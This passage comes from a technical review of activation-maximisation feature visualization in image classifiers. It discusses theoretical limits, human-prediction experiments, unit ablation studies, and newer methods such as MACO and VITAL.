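The result for weighted sums is the most surprising, because activation maximisation is supposed to return a copy of such a unit's weights. For example, the units with responses $0.01 + 0.99x_1 - 0.01x_2$ and $0.99 + 0.01x_1 - 0.99x_2$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. The best image doesn't show this difference because each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, so the image depends only on the sign of each weight. If the search limited the image's norm instead, the best images of length 1 would be about (1.00, −0.01) and (0.01, −1.00), which would reveal the weights. This part of the theorem therefore depends on the pixel limits, which Punjabi and colleagues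 also imposed.

If the slope is limited, the response must stay high for some distance around the best image. Adversarial training tends to make slopes shallower, so the theorem gives some reason to trust the images of robust networks more than those of ordinary ones.

A guarantee of this kind is a demanding standard. The error in the theorem is the largest over all possible images, including static that no network will ever have to classify, and the theorem proves only that a misleading unit exists, not how common such units are. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but that whether it does is an open problem. A researcher also usually knows more than $\Phi$. For the "6" output of an accurate digit classifier, the test set already shows that nearly all real sixes get a high response. The image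 would have to show which strokes cause that response, and a single maximum does not guarantee that it can.

They also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction in the first steps of a search. People who had seen a unit's images predicted its behaviour better when the gradient turned less (rank correlation −0.36). The straightness of the whole search path was not related to how well people predicted, so this support is tentative.

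A network's accuracy does not indicate whether its images are misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret's added function already implied this for logits. Geirhos and colleagues then altered a real network so that activation maximisation produced arbitrary pictures for its output units, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

### Human predictions from synthetic and real images

The theorem does not establish how well people can predict what activates ordinary units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured this for GoogLeNet. They showed ten people example images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs activates it strongly. A later study repeated this task on nine vision models.

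Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images as examples. With real photographs, they reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between synthetic images and photographs was wider in a second experiment, where 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants. Units that researchers had picked for their readable images were not significantly easier than units picked at random.

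Synthetic images therefore give some information about how units respond to photographs, but less than examples from the dataset do. The test images were also photographs, which could be seen as giving the dataset examples an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues answer that synthetic images are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This answer is right for discriminative power, because the error rate depends on those inputs.

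Their task was deliberately easy, however, because each pair contrasted a photograph from the top of the unit's activation range with one from the bottom. Classification errors mostly happen between these extremes, for example on a "4" that is nearly closed at the top. Scoring 82% on extreme cases is therefore weak evidence of whether people could predict which digits a network will confuse. Borowski and colleagues also caution that their results do not show whether such images are useful for comparing different networks.

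This task also could not test the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate features that usually occur together in real ones. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different part of each with a plain square. One square was placed to keep the activation as high as possible, and the other to lower it as much as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, which should be easy for anyone who knows what the unit responds to.

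The study used 323 online participants and two of the researchers themselves. Different groups of participants saw different kinds of examples:

| Examples shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixtures of both, or photographs blurred around the important patch | 66–67% |

Synthetic images raised participants' accuracy by about seven percentage points over having no examples, and photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast, without considering the unit, was correct 63% of the time. The researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the other participants. The covering square had a fixed size and could not cover a feature exactly, which may have made every kind of example look less useful. Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign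 that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do.

This makes it risky to infer from a class image that the baseline relies only on the loop of a "6". Covering the tail or part of the loop in real sixes and recording how much each network's score falls would test this more directly, without anyone having to interpret a picture.

### Removing units and counting errors

An image is evidence of discriminative power only if it shows a feature that the unit responds to, the feature occurs in real inputs, and the network depends on it to tell classes apart. An ablation tests the last condition directly by counting the extra errors the network makes without the feature.

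Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this method to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter most. They measured this preference with a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class it responds to most strongly, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average response to the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for sixes and 0.1 for other digits scores 0.8. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased.

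In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that finding the inputs that most activate single units, as activation maximisation does, "may be misleading".

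This warning applies more to hidden units than to the class images of 2020. An output unit has to be class-selective for the network to classify at all, so the "6" output clearly matters for recognising sixes. But people who explain a class image usually assume that the network has a unit or a small group of units for each visible part, such as the tail, and that these parts matter because they are characteristic of the class. The ablations give little support to this assumption.

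They also averaged over all classes, which hides damage to a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. When they measured damage class by class, more selective units did tend to matter more. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none.

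Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence here that looking at a unit can indicate what it contributes. They displayed each unit through the photographs that activate it most, and these matched well with the classes on which accuracy fell when they removed the unit. For example, removing a unit whose photographs showed waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. They still needed the ablation to establish this, and their displays used real images instead of synthetic ones.

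Ablation also has limits. If two units both detect the tail of a "6", removing only one may change nothing, even though the network needs the tail. The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the unit's response. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average response did more damage than fixing them at zero. As the suppressor example showed, ablation measures what a feature contributes but doesn't show what it depicts.

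Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise a further problem. Removing a unit from a finished network shows whether that network needs the unit, but not whether the network had to learn such units in the first place. They therefore changed the training instead, adding the average selectivity of the hidden units to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

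A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. For an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With selectivity at 0.12, a third of its usual value, accuracy was about the same as with normal training. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual value. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%.

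Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had shifted to combinations of units, where the penalty would not apply. The most selective combinations they could find had become less selective too. A layer can therefore separate classes well through many units that each respond to several classes. Images of the individual units in such a network would look ambiguous, even though the layer as a whole had plenty of discriminative power.

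### Whether more natural images are more faithful

Geirhos and colleagues call activation maximisation a useful tool for analysing hidden representations. They recommend using it alongside real examples and other methods to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them. For example, the images suggest the loop-only account of the baseline's "6", and errors on real digits could test it.

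Newer methods try to make the images more natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced one called MACO. It treats an image as a sum of waves, each of which has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average in real photographs and searches only over the phases:

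$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ contains the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. The random changes $\tau$ crop the image and add noise, and $a$ is the activation of the target unit. The search cannot fill the image with fine static, because the strength of the fine waves is fixed. It can still change the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects.

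MACO's images were closer to real photographs of their class than images from two older methods on all three networks tested. Six other classifiers recognised between 48% and 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% of images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Fel and colleagues also gave 174 people the task with covered photographs. People who saw MACO's images predicted the networks' responses significantly better than people who saw the older method's images, who did not do significantly better than people shown no images. This is good evidence that a more natural image can be more informative about real inputs, at least for output units.

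Other results from the same study show that more natural images can be worse at maximising activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise, the images' average logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network. If a network relies on a spurious feature, showing that feature may require an image with an unnatural mixture of waves. MACO does not allow such an image, and it would score worse on their measures of quality.

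MACO's fixed magnitudes would also affect a comparison like the 2020 one, because every MACO image has the same amount of fine detail, whichever network it comes from. If the baseline responds to grain and the capsule network does not, MACO would hide much of that difference.

Instead of maximising an activation, the method in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations are distributed like those of a set of real images, such as photographs of one class. It compares the distributions for each channel in several layers by sorting both lists of activations and averaging the squared differences. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 0.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0 for a real image, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for a synthetic one that repeats the same motif everywhere. The error is 0.44, so the method discourages the repetition. A single copy of the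 motif in a different corner would add no error.

The resulting pictures are visibly cleaner than MACO's on modern networks, though Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult. The pictures would probably also do better in the layer-by-layer sanity check, but mainly because the method optimises each image to produce activations like those of real images.

VITAL's class images are hard to use as evidence about discriminative power because the method matches activations from real images. Suppose that a digit network's early layers respond to every stroke, but its "6" output ignores the tail. Real sixes have tails, so matching the early activations would put a tail in the image, and a network that uses only the loop would appear to use the whole digit. Weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit can reduce this problem, but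 the result depends on how accurate those estimates are. Görgün and colleagues introduced the weighting mainly for hidden units, where it removes background such as the grass around an animal.

In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that also presents MACO, Fel (2024) tested whether heat maps of relevant pixels help users. The maps were enough to expose a bias in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel attributes this partly to heat maps showing which parts of an image influence a network's output but not what the network detects there, and uses MACO to show what it detects.
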